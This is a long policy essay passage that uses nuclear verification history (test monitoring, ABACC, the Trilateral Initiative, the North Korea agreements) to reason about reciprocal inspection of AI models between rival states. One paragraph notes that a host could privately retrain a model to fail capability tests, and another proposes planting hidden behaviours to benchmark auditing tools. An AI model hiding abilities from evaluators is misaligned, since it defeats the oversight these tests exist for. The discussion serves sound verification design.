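This time the response came in eight days, whereas the test moratorium had gone unmatched for a year and a half. The most important difference was probably what the rival had to give up. In 1985 the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing because it was developing new weapons. By 1991 the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and American artillery shells in West Germany had lost most of their purpose. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, both governments also had reason to want Soviet warheads moved to safer places before the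 country broke up.

The two governments also knew each other much better by then. They had measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, American and Soviet inspectors had spent three years visiting missile sites, and Bush and Gorbachev had signed a treaty on long-range weapons in July 1991. The autumn announcements came near the end of a long process of building trust, so they are poor evidence that a bold gesture can start one.

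The Kennedy and Gorbachev moves are better evidence that informal moves can speed up cooperation between states that already trust each other somewhat. Bunn and Holloway began studying such moves in 1990 because treaties took so long to negotiate, while political change had made quick reductions possible. Two states that had completed several steps of a schedule might similarly add tests simply by announcing them.

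The 1991 pledges were fast but came without inspections, so neither side could be sure how many warheads the other had destroyed. The two governments could tolerate that doubt because they could both benefit from getting rid of obsolete weapons. The same level of doubt would be unacceptable to a host that has let a rival fine-tune its best model.

### Counting the moves that failed

Historians tend to write about gestures that worked. Suppose that rival states have made 40 unilateral gestures and their opponents matched eight of them. If historians describe all eight successes and only two of the 32 failures, a reader will find that GRIT worked in eight cases out of ten, when the true rate is one in five. (These numbers are invented, because nobody has a full list.)

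Spangler (1991), in *Force and accommodation in world politics*, studies crises where leaders combined threats and concessions, and says he is especially interested in those where the combination worked. Choosing cases this way suits his purpose of illustrating a style of diplomacy, but it can't show how often the style succeeds. He also admits that it is hard to tell how much the threats and the concessions each contributed.

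Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, offers a more informative comparison because it includes a failure. Gorbachev accepted a united Germany inside NATO but would not give way to Japan over the Kurile Islands. Germany and Japan were about equally powerful, and Moscow had more at stake in Germany, so Soviet weakness alone does not explain the difference. Forsberg attributes it largely to the trust that Soviet and German leaders had built by talking to each other. With only two cases, though, other differences between the countries could also be responsible.

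Statistical studies avoid much of the selection problem by counting unsuccessful moves as well. The best known, Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990), examines how the United States, the Soviet Union and China treated one another between 1948 and 1989. It uses events data, which record public acts such as speeches, treaties and military threats and score each one by how friendly or hostile it was. Adding up the scores for each period gives a measure of how each country treated each of the others over time.

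They then estimated how far each country's conduct depended on its own past conduct and how far on the others'. A simplified version for two countries, with invented numbers, looks like this:

A(t) = 0.5 × A(t − 1) + 0.3 × S(t − 1)

A(t) is American friendliness towards the Soviet Union in month t, and S(t) is Soviet friendliness towards the United States. The 0.5 measures routine, or how much the Americans carry on as before. The 0.3 measures reciprocity. If it were zero, Soviet gestures would have no effect.

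Suppose the Soviet equation has the same two numbers. A single Soviet gesture worth 10 points then raises American friendliness by 3 points in each of the next two months, but the effect falls to about a third of a point after a year. If the Soviets repeat the gesture every month, American friendliness rises towards a level almost 19 points higher. Persistence can therefore work even when reciprocity is only moderate, as Osgood expected.

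Goldstein and Freeman found that the United States, the Soviet Union and China did reciprocate, and that relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". Including China matters because, as they complain in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), most earlier research had looked only at the two superpowers. They also simulated several strategies, and according to Schneider and colleagues, the most effective was a version of GRIT in which cooperation grows steadily.

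These first moves are the strongest historical evidence that gestures can work between hostile powers. However, Schneider and colleagues point out that Goldstein and Freeman called Soviet policy in the mid-1980s a "super-version" of GRIT without testing whether the initiatives, or something else, had changed relations.

Schneider and colleagues used events from 1948 to 1989 to test what changed Soviet conduct towards the United States. They modelled its usual fluctuations, then checked whether it shifted after Gorbachev took office, after his main arms control proposals, or in response to American pressure in the early 1980s. Gorbachev's arrival had the largest effect, and American pressure seems to have contributed less. The Soviets took unilateral initiatives, but hostile acts cancelled out their effect.

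They concede that a new leader and his new policies are hard to separate in the data. Their test also measures what changed Soviet conduct, while a state considering a first move wants to know how its rival will respond. Still, if the choice of leader explains most of the change in Soviet conduct, a strategy for making concessions can achieve much less than its supporters claim.

George Downs and David Rocke, whose work Schneider and colleagues also summarise, add that large gestures are likely to succeed only if the rival probably doesn't have "deadlock" preferences, meaning it would rather continue the contest than have both sides hold back. A US government that would rather have no access to Chinese models than grant access to its own has such preferences, and would refuse to open its models however much access Beijing gave.

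Events data also omit whatever governments keep secret, so they provide little evidence about whether a rival would respect the terms of access when unobserved.

### What a first mover can take back

| Year | First move | The other side's response | Could the first mover reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Soviet Union agrees to leave Austria | Western troops leave too, and the leaders meet | Only by force |
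| 1963 | United States stops atmospheric tests | Soviet Union does the same and signs a treaty | Yes, by testing again |
| 1985 | Soviet Union stops all nuclear tests | United States keeps testing | Yes, and it did in 1987 |
| 1988 | Soviet Union announces troop cuts | Little at first | Yes, slowly and at some cost |
| 1991 | United States withdraws short-range nuclear weapons | Soviet Union announces similar withdrawals | Yes, until it destroyed them |

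Most of these moves were easy to reverse, as Osgood intended. In the Belfer Center article, Bunn describes GRIT's steps as small and reversible enough not to endanger the side that takes them, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary does nothing, the first mover can reverse the step with little loss.

Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium on nuclear tests deprived the Soviet Union of a year and a half of test results, but the country could resume testing and start catching up. If he had instead given American scientists access to Soviet weapon designs for that period, they would have kept what they learned after he ended the offer. Opening an AI model is more like sharing weapon designs, so a host that continued without its rival reciprocating would give away more every month.

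A state can therefore safely offer only small things on its own, such as its test methods or a few thousand queries to a model already on public sale. It would do better to make any larger offer conditional on a matching one from its rival.

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests GRIT to reduce the risks of AI competition, and thinks the European Union is the power most likely to start. The EU cares less about military advantage in AI than the United States, China or Russia, and because it is behind, it would benefit from a slower race. These are good reasons for the EU to go first, but they also make its example less persuasive. Washington and Beijing mainly want to know about each other's models, and neither would learn from a European gesture how the other would use the access it was given.

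## Nuclear inspections that deepened step by step

Kennedy and Gorbachev could make most of their gestures without letting a foreign inspector near a weapon. A schedule of model access requires more, because the rival's evaluators must examine the sensitive object itself. In four nuclear cases that come closer to this, rivals started with something fairly harmless and moved gradually towards test sites, secret plants or material from warheads. Two led to working inspections, and two stopped before the most important step.

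### American and Soviet test monitoring, 1986 to 1990

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were complying, but neither ratified it for 16 years. The Reagan administration's stated reason was that it could not measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that this was largely a pretext for continuing to test. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group involved in the dispute, so the article's view of official motives is partisan, though its technical argument is easier to check.

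Private scientists took the first step. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, wanted to put seismometers around the American test site in Nevada to detect secret tests. He realised that nobody would fund a project that seemed to favour Moscow, and a colleague suggested monitoring both countries. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalls drafting identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev in January 1986. A Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also ask Reagan to join Gorbachev's moratorium on testing, and that demand ended the attempt. Cochran then turned to scientists instead, and the proposal reached Yevgeny Velikhov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences through an American physicist visiting Moscow.

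In May 1986 the Academy and the NRDC agreed on three stations near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a leading Soviet scientist as saying that the aim was to convince sceptics that instruments on Soviet soil could verify a test ban. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues, describes how American university researchers set up the first station on 9 July. The Soviet Union risked little, because a seismometer records tremors and reveals nothing about how a bomb works. The US government risked even less, because the NRDC could not commit it to anything.

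The private stations made it harder to claim that Moscow would never allow such instruments. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 official stations. The White House refused, while complaining that seismologists had no data from Soviet territory. But in April 1988 American universities and the US Geological Survey started a joint programme with the Soviet Academy. It planned about 20 stations in the Soviet Union and a similar number in the United States, whose data would go to the Soviet side.

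The dispute over accuracy began with this formula, which turns the strength of seismic waves into an estimate of a bomb's power, or yield:

M = A + B log q + b

M is the measured magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, A and B are constants from tests of known yield, and b corrects for the rock. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the signal, while the rock under Kazakhstan lets most of it through, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American one of the same yield. When American scientists applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, where the rock also absorbs little, they estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

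In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid missing a violation. If Kazakh rock had the same effect as Alaskan rock, a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like 375 kilotons with no correction and about 194 with half the correction. (Magnitudes are logarithmic, so half the correction divides the estimate by the square root of 3.75.) Largely because of this cautious choice, the US government spent much of the 1980s accusing Moscow of "likely" violations. The treaty provided for an exchange of test data that would have helped settle the matter, but only after ratification, which the United States was putting off.

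Seismic estimates had random error too. American officials put the error factor at two, which means that 95 percent of readings for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of reading 150 or lower and about the same chance of reading over 600, and a country that cheated could not control which error it got. Defense Department witnesses nevertheless cited the error factor when they told Congress that a test measured at 150 might really be 300. Analysts could also have reduced the error by combining estimates from independent types of seismic wave. If each estimate has an error factor of K, then Z of them together have a factor of K^(1/√Z), so three estimates with a factor of 2 give about 1.5.

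The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it from the end. The speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield, with a claimed error factor of 1.3. But if the technicians get the distance between cable and bomb wrong by one metre, a reading near 150 kilotons can be off by about 50 kilotons. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic methods. It also needs advance notice and the host's help, so it cannot detect a secret test. A former Pentagon official wrote that some of his colleagues saw this as a virtue, because work on CORRTEX took time away from work on a complete test ban.

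The two governments dealt with the dispute by testing both methods on real bombs. Weapons scientists joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987, and in May 1988 the foreign ministers signed an agreement for a Joint Verification Experiment, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would explode one device and let the other country measure the explosion on site.

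| Date | What the hosts opened | What the visitors could check |
|---|---|---|
| July 1986 | Land near the Soviet test site | Tremors |
| January 1988 | Both test sites, for short visits | Layout and working conditions |
| Spring and summer 1988 | Both sites, for crews preparing the experiment | Holes, cables and nearby rock |
| 17 August 1988 | A nuclear test in Nevada | Its yield |
| 14 September 1988 | A nuclear test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan | Its yield |
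| December 1990 | All larger tests, under the treaty | Their yields |

The 1988 visits were long. The United States had 34 technicians at the Soviet site that June, and six Soviet scientists had been in Nevada during three other American tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. The day before the first joint test, the newspaper's *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that each side was to try both methods in the joint tests and share the data.

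The Nevada result embarrassed Washington. CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, over the 150-kiloton limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS said distant seismometers had measured 140. American officials insisted the test was legal, and it may well have been, since both figures are within the margin of error for a test below 150. But the United States now appeared to have broken the limit according to the instrument it had promoted, and it had to make the same argument about measurement error that Moscow could have made for years.

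New protocols followed in June 1990, letting each side inspect the other's site for tests planned above 35 kilotons and measure the yield of those above 50 kilotons, by cable or from seismic stations in the host country. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it took effect on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

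Participants valued the experiment for other reasons. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought personal contact with American physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, said the two sides had built trust by working step by step. Their fond memories can't prove that the experiment changed either government's views. But the experiment brought scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories together for the first time, and they kept working together into the 2000s.

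### Argentina and Brazil, 1980 to 1991

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were both under military rule and had nuclear activities that international inspectors could not see. In 1979 they settled a years-long dispute over dams on the Paraná River, and in May 1980 their presidents signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation. It provided for joint research and trade but did not open any secret plant to inspection.

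In November 1983, after first telling Brazil's president, Argentina announced that it had learned to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. By 1985 both countries had civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina and José Sarney in Brazil, who set up a joint working group on nuclear policy that year. When Brazil announced its own enrichment programme in 1987, it also gave Argentina advance notice.

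Sarney visited the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Alfonsín visited the Brazilian one at Aramar in April 1988. These visits verified almost nothing, because a president on a guided tour can't tell how much uranium a plant has enriched. But each leader had publicly admitted his rival to a site that had recently been secret, which made it harder for anyone at home to argue that technicians should stay out, and visits by experts followed.

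In 1990 Brazil and Argentina agreed on a common system for tracking nuclear material, and in July 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Its inspectors from each country check the other's plants. In December 1991 both countries and ABACC signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, that added outside inspectors.

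ABACC's inspectors mainly do accounting. If a hypothetical plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90 left. If the inspectors find 89, someone has to explain the missing kilogram. This doesn't require the inspectors to understand every machine, and Brazil has kept its centrifuges behind panels to protect their design. When the IAEA objected to such panels at another plant in 2004, the two sides reached a compromise that gave inspectors a better view of the pipes and valves but kept the centrifuges largely hidden.

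These steps came in a different order from those in the running schedule. Argentina and Brazil opened their most sensitive buildings early to visitors who could learn little there, and brought in skilled inspectors later. Two AI powers could similarly admit officials to a secured test room before admitting engineers.

The case is encouraging, but the rivalry was mild. Neither country had a nuclear weapon, and they had not fought each other since the 1850s. The return to civilian rule probably explains much of the speed after 1985, but cooperation had already begun under the generals who signed the 1980 agreement.

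### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996 to 2002

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more plutonium than they needed for weapons. Each wanted proof that the other would not put its surplus back into warheads. In 1996, they and the IAEA began working out how international inspectors could monitor this material, including parts of dismantled warheads whose shape and composition were secret.

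They considered four levels of verification, which Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, sets out. Thomas Shea ran the IAEA's office for the project.

| Level | What inspectors would confirm |
|---|---|
| 1 | Material with no secret properties stays out of weapons |
| 2 | So does material in secret forms, though inspectors do not establish that it came from warheads |
| 3 | The items are real warheads or specified parts of them |
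| 4 | The host has removed those warheads from its missiles and dismantled them |

The parties chose level 2. The first level would have needed no new methods, and the third raised much greater security problems. Every existing measurement technique turned out to be too revealing if inspectors saw the raw data, according to Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*. The parties therefore put the instruments behind an information barrier, a shielded enclosure that takes full measurements but shows inspectors only whether the item passes. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three questions it had to answer:

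1. Is there plutonium in the container?
2. Is it weapons-grade?
3. Is there more of it than a minimum set for that facility?

The system measured gamma rays to answer the first two questions and counted neutrons to find the mass. Plutonium was weapons-grade if it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, two forms of the metal that give off different gamma rays. A green light meant yes and a red light meant no. In an invented example, if the minimum was 2 kilograms and a container held 3.1, the inspectors would see a green light and learn only that it held more than 2. A watchdog circuit shut the system down if anyone opened it.

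The minimum mass has to stay fixed for this to work. An inspector who could change it and repeat the test would halve the range of possible masses each time, and ten answers would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. Negotiators who agree on pass-or-fail tests for AI models would need the same rule, or a visitor could recover a model's exact score.

Nobody fully solved the problem of how to trust the box. If the IAEA supplied it, the American or Russian security services would examine it by secret methods, and might then refuse to return it or to explain what was wrong. If the host built it, the IAEA had to make sure that it was not rigged to show a green light. The parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together. They also planned to give inspectors reference samples, some of which should pass and some fail. This check would catch a box that always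 showed green, but a rigged box that could recognise the samples might still pass.

Inspectors would have needed to measure only a random sample of the containers. The working group treated the loss of about 1 percent of the monitored stock as strategically significant. If 10 containers out of 1,000 were fakes, inspectors would need to measure about 260 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

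By late 2001 the parties were close to a model agreement, under which a state could not withdraw material it had submitted. They had also largely settled arrangements for a first storage site in each country. Then the new Bush and Putin governments lost interest. In a later conference abstract, Shea writes that they "decided to end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". The parties declared the project complete in September 2002, and no inspection ever took place.

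Accounts differ on how ready the Trilateral Initiative was. The working group's final report found no technical obstacle. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer who worked on the project, thinks it proved that inspectors could verify secret material without learning the secrets, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. Mayhew is more cautious, pointing out that the parties had not settled how to authenticate the equipment, who would pay, or when material would count as permanently unusable. Shea himself had called authentication the IAEA's hardest task less than a year before the initiative ended. The concept was sound, and scientists demonstrated an information barrier at Los Alamos in 2000. But American and Russian laboratories, which kept working on the initiative's design after it ended, did not demonstrate their prototype until 2009.

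Officials may have taken too long. Four US energy secretaries, three Russian atomic energy ministers and two heads of the IAEA held office during the project's first five years, and each newcomer had to take up a priority that someone else had set. A separate US-Russian agreement on disposing of plutonium also drew attention away from the project.

### American and Chinese laboratories, 1994 to 1999

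American nuclear weapons laboratories began a smaller exchange with their Chinese counterparts in 1994. Government committees on both sides approved the topics and chose the participants. The Americans also checked the visitors' backgrounds, limited where they could go, and briefed their own scientists on how to handle sensitive questions.

The exchange deepened slowly. Planning meetings in 1995 and 1996 led to a two-week workshop in Beijing in March 1997 on protecting nuclear material from theft. A second workshop in 1998 covered where to place cameras, alarms and measuring instruments. That year the two sides also set up a demonstration storage site at a Beijing institute. The Americans brought cameras, locks and a barcode system, and the Chinese supplied the building, fences and radiation detectors. The next steps would have been to install similar protection at a working fuel plant and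 to carry out a joint experiment on monitoring nuclear tests.

Each side also refused some cooperation. In the early 1990s Chinese scientists asked for help with an old type of lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a warhead. Washington did not help, partly because officials were unsure how to explain the locks without revealing too much about American weapons. In 1996 an American laboratory proposed an experiment to improve seismic monitoring, but the institute thought to run China's test site declined. It feared the results would let the Americans work out the yields of past Chinese tests.

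That fear was reasonable. The US-Soviet dispute over yields had shown how much more useful a seismic record becomes once the analyst knows the local rock. A single calibration would have helped analysts interpret decades of old recordings. AI models may present a similar problem. A rival that has already collected millions of a model's answers could learn more from them after a short look at how the model works, so a host has to consider what the visitor has already collected.

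In January 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, completed a secret report alleging that China had stolen American weapon designs. The committee named the laboratory exchanges as one opportunity for spying. A public version of the report followed in May. Scholars at Stanford University published a detailed rebuttal later that year, and many of the report's main claims have not held up well. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, with 59 offences and held him for nine months, then dropped every charge except one of mishandling defence information.

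The exchange ended, probably mainly because of the Cox Report. NATO aircraft had also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, after which Beijing broke off several security talks with Washington. There is no public evidence that the exchange itself leaked anything important, but neither government would be likely to publish proof of a successful theft.

### Comparing the four

| Case | Parity | Change of government | Fear of espionage | Stability of what was inspected |
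|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet tests | Close | Gorbachev's rise made it possible | Moderate, since visitors measured yields and not designs | High: the rock stays the same, and a yield is fixed once the bomb explodes |
| Argentina and Brazil | Close | Civilian rule sped it up | Moderate, so Brazil hid its centrifuges | High: inspectors can weigh uranium, and plants last for decades |
| Trilateral Initiative | Close in weapons, though Russia had less money | New presidents ended it | High, but the information barrier reduced it | Very high: plutonium barely changes in storage |
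| US-Chinese laboratories | United States far ahead | None, but Congress turned against it | High, and it helped to end the exchange | Hardly tested, because the two sides mostly exchanged methods |

Both successes involved parties of similar strength, which made it easier to exchange equivalent access. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, thought the exchanges with China were riskier than those with Russia, because scientists from a less advanced programme could learn more from each visit. But the Trilateral Initiative failed even though the United States and Russia were also close to parity.

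New leaders started one of these processes, sped up another and stopped a third. The arrangements that survived had become law or had a permanent staff. ABACC has outlasted every president who helped create it. The Trilateral Initiative, which had only a draft agreement and a working group, ended without either government having to break a promise.

Suspicion of spying did the most damage where one side already saw the other as a thief. Careful procedures did not save the Chinese exchange, even though its contents were less sensitive than the Soviet warhead tests. Any exchange on AI would start amid Washington's accusations of distillation, in conditions closer to those of the Chinese exchange in 1999 than to those of US-Soviet cooperation in 1988.

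Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since the conditions often occurred together. The importance of a stable object is the hardest to judge, because the object did not change quickly in any of the four.

### What carries over to AI models

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that nuclear verification works because it rests on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm. They cite two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no comparable test for most of the dangers that worry governments.

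The most basic difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. ABACC's material accounting works because a kilogram of uranium can't be in two places. A stolen container of plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, but someone who copies a model leaves the original where it was. Sampling is also less useful for models, because one stolen copy is the whole model, whereas stealing 1 percent of a plutonium stock yields only that 1 percent. The Trilateral Initiative's rule that submitted material could never be withdrawn has no direct equivalent, because a host could lock up a set of weights forever and run a duplicate elsewhere.

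An information barrier for AI would also face cheating that is harder to prevent. In the Trilateral Initiative, a host wanted a green light to prove that it was giving up real weapons material. To cheat, it would have had to make something that gave off the same radiation as several kilograms of plutonium. In most tests of dangerous abilities, an AI host wants a red light, meaning that the model can't do what the evaluators fear. Hiding an ability is easier than faking plutonium. Although Soviet officials couldn't adjust a nuclear explosion after seeing the American measurements, an AI host that knows the test questions can retrain its model in private until it fails them.

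Speed is a serious problem, though perhaps less serious than it seems. Four years passed between the start of the Trilateral Initiative and the Los Alamos demonstration, and 13 before the laboratories could show the later prototype. AI developers replace their models within months, so anything inspectors certify for one model will be out of date before they finish. But each nuclear test could also involve a new device, and the 1990 protocols did not have to be renegotiated each time because they gave each side rights over any explosion above a certain size, whatever the bomb's design. An access agreement could likewise cover every model a host runs in a named place, and the parties could certify a test room once and load each new model into it. They would still have to inspect the room again whenever a model was too large for the room's chips.

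Siddiqui and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a case of rivals cooperating on verification methods, and it may be the most useful of the four to copy. The experiment was meant to test how well the instruments worked. Two states could do the same for AI without exposing a secret model. Each would plant a hidden behaviour in an open-weight model, as in AuditBench, and the other would look for it with the tools allowed at each access step. The state that planted the behaviour would know the right answer, so both sides would learn how often each tool misses a hidden behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm.

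The two states would do well to run such a trial before either has accused the other of breaking the terms. In the 1980s American officials built caution into their estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields, then treated the high estimates as signs of cheating. An evaluator who assumes the worst about every ambiguous result from a rival's model could make the same mistake. The host could use agreed error rates to dispute such a reading, but they would help less if the evaluators' own government wanted the tests to fail. Van der Vink and Paine think this is what happened in Washington, where the institutions that judged whether a test ban was verifiable also opposed one.

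## Step-for-step bargains with North Korea and Iran

In the test-site, laboratory and plutonium exchanges, the parties mostly agreed on each step after seeing how the last one had gone. Negotiators on the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes instead wrote a sequence of conditional steps into the agreements, often with dates. These agreements are therefore the closest real examples of how a written schedule works and fails. But the obligations were unequal, because one state shut down or opened its nuclear sites in exchange for fuel, reactors or sanctions relief. North Korea, for example, never got to inspect an American reactor in return.

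### The Agreed Framework of 1994

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to acquire nuclear weapons, in 1985. In 1992 it declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It reportedly admitted to extracting about 90 grams of plutonium from spent fuel in a single operation, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's auditors. IAEA inspectors concluded that it had extracted plutonium several times since 1989. North Korea then restricted the inspections and announced that it would leave the treaty, and there were fears of war.

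On 21 October 1994 the two governments signed the *Agreed Framework* between the United States and North Korea (1994), which set out this exchange:

| When | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freezes its reactors and plutonium plant, and lets the IAEA monitor the freeze | |
| Within three months | Reduces barriers to trade | Reduce barriers to trade and start delivering fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year |
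| Once there is a contract for new reactors | Lets the IAEA resume inspections at sites outside the freeze | Start the reactor project |
| Once "a significant portion" of the project is complete | Lets the IAEA take every step it thinks necessary to check the 1992 declaration | Deliver the key nuclear components, but only afterwards |
| When the new reactors are complete (target date 2003) | Finishes dismantling its old facilities | Hand over two reactors that are less suited to making bomb material |

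American officials would have preferred to check the declaration sooner, but told GAO that North Korea would not agree to it. They also thought the United States was risking little, because if North Korea broke off the deal early, it would have some fuel oil and the "empty shells" of two reactors, and its nuclear programme would have been frozen until then.

In November 1994 IAEA inspectors confirmed that North Korea had shut down the three working facilities in its plutonium programme and stopped construction on two unfinished reactors. For the next eight years they monitored the freeze with seals, cameras and inspections at as little as 20 minutes' notice. But they still did not know how much plutonium North Korea already had, which was the question that had started the crisis.

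### Evidence that does not last

Some of the evidence decayed while the inspectors waited. Spent fuel holds a record of how a reactor has run, partly in short-lived radioactive substances. Caesium-134, for example, halves about every two years, so only about a sixteenth remains after eight.

North Korea had already unloaded its main reactor in May 1994 without letting the IAEA select and secure sample rods, and the agency called the damage irreversible. After the agreement, North Korea let American specialists pack the fuel into canisters but refused to let the IAEA measure its plutonium. It also refused to allow instruments on the tanks of liquid waste at its plutonium plant, which held further evidence of past work. Seals on the tanks were not enough, because someone could have altered the waste through pipes that inspectors could not reach.

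North Korea said it would show everything when the time came, and GAO found that position consistent with the timetable. No clause explicitly required North Korea to preserve evidence until then, but the State Department considered that duty "implicit" in its promise to cooperate. From 1995, the IAEA repeatedly warned that any chance of verifying the declaration "might be lost".

If negotiators have to postpone the hardest disclosure, they can require the host to preserve the evidence from the first day. For an AI model, the host could hand over a hash of its training records at step 0 and open the records at step 4. Inspectors could then use the hash to detect any change made in between, but not to tell whether the records were complete at step 0. Completeness was the IAEA's main doubt about North Korea's declaration.

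### Delays on both sides

The United States did not want to commit to a construction schedule, so "a significant portion" had no date. In 1995 it founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) with South Korea and Japan to build the reactors, but work on the site did not start until August 1997. A year later North Korea fired a missile over Japan. The Japanese government, which had promised $1 billion of the estimated $4.6 billion cost, froze its funding, according to The Japan Times' *KEDO agrees to start work on Pyongyang reactor* (1999). North Korean labourers spent nearly two years on strike for higher pay, and KEDO hired workers through the government of Uzbekistan, as Nuclear Engineering International's *KEDO to be delayed* reported.

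KEDO also completed its 1997 fuel oil deliveries two months late, partly because it was short of money and partly because North Korea had poor facilities for unloading and storing the oil. Arms Control Association's *'Canning,' Fuel Deliveries On Track in North Korea* adds that KEDO had borrowed more than a third of the $120 million it had spent on oil since 1995. In his *Letter of Assurances* (Clinton, 1994), President Bill Clinton had promised North Korea's leader that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and fuel, but he could not make Congress pay for them.

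KEDO poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002, and by then it did not expect to finish before 2008 (Kerr 2002, *KEDO Pours Concrete for North Korean Nuclear Reactor*). The IAEA needed three to four years to check North Korea's declaration, so Washington wanted inspections to start at once. North Korea reportedly refused to allow them for at least three more years. Even if inspections had begun in August 2005, they would have ended between August 2008 and August 2009. KEDO could have delivered the key components only after that, so the first reactor could not have been ready in 2008.

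North Korea pointed out that the United States would miss its 2003 target for the reactors, and the Americans could reply that North Korea was itself holding up their construction. Because a reactor takes a decade to build and a freeze takes only a month, the reactors were always likely to fall behind the freeze.

### The collapse of 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. Inspectors at the frozen plutonium facilities could miss this programme even if they did their job perfectly, much as a visitor can examine a declared AI model without learning about a hidden one.

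KEDO suspended the fuel oil in November 2002. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that North Korea announced on 12 December that it would end the freeze, and that between 21 and 24 December it cut seals and disabled cameras, including those at a pond with more than 8,000 spent fuel rods. It adds that on 27 December North Korea told the inspectors to leave, and that the last two were due to go on 31 December. North Korea declared its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and KEDO suspended the reactor project that November.

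North Korea argued that the inspectors had been there only to monitor a bargain with Washington, so their mission ended when the bargain did. The IAEA replied that its own earlier agreement with North Korea was still binding. The IAEA may have had the better legal argument, but it had no way to keep its staff in the country.

The framework kept the plutonium in those rods out of weapons for eight years. But North Korea had only paused its programme. It got back the rods and the plant it needed to use them, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006.

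### Action for action, 2007 and 2008

The next attempt came from the Six-Party Talks among the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia. In *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007), the six governments agreed to proceed by "action for action". That October, *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007) added deadlines for the next phase.

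| Phase | North Korea's part | The others' part | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Shut and seal its Yongbyon facilities and readmit the IAEA | Start delivering 50,000 tons of fuel oil | 60 days, or 14 April 2007 | Shutdown in July 2007 |
| Second | Disable three facilities and declare all its nuclear programmes | Bring aid up to the equivalent of 1 million tons of fuel oil | 31 December 2007 | Declaration in June 2008, disablement unfinished |

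The first phase ran late because of a dispute over about $25 million of North Korean money, frozen in a Macau bank after action by the US Treasury. The February text did not mention the dispute. A schedule can stall over a grievance it omits, even if it covers every promised step.

The second phase failed over verification. North Korea had promised a "complete and correct" declaration by a fixed date. The Arms Control Association notes that the texts did not require a protocol for verifying the declaration and that North Korea considered verification a task for the third phase. The United States wanted a protocol before it would take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. It had promised to move towards removal "in parallel with" North Korea's actions, but had set no date.

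Washington and Pyongyang each thought the other owed the next move. North Korea stopped disabling its facilities and then began to reverse the work, as Kim describes in *The Torturous Dilemma*. In October 2008 the State Department announced an understanding that experts could visit all declared sites, visit undeclared ones by mutual consent, and take samples. Washington removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism on 11 October, and North Korea resumed disablement. VOA carried an American government editorial that presented this as proof that "action for action" was working.

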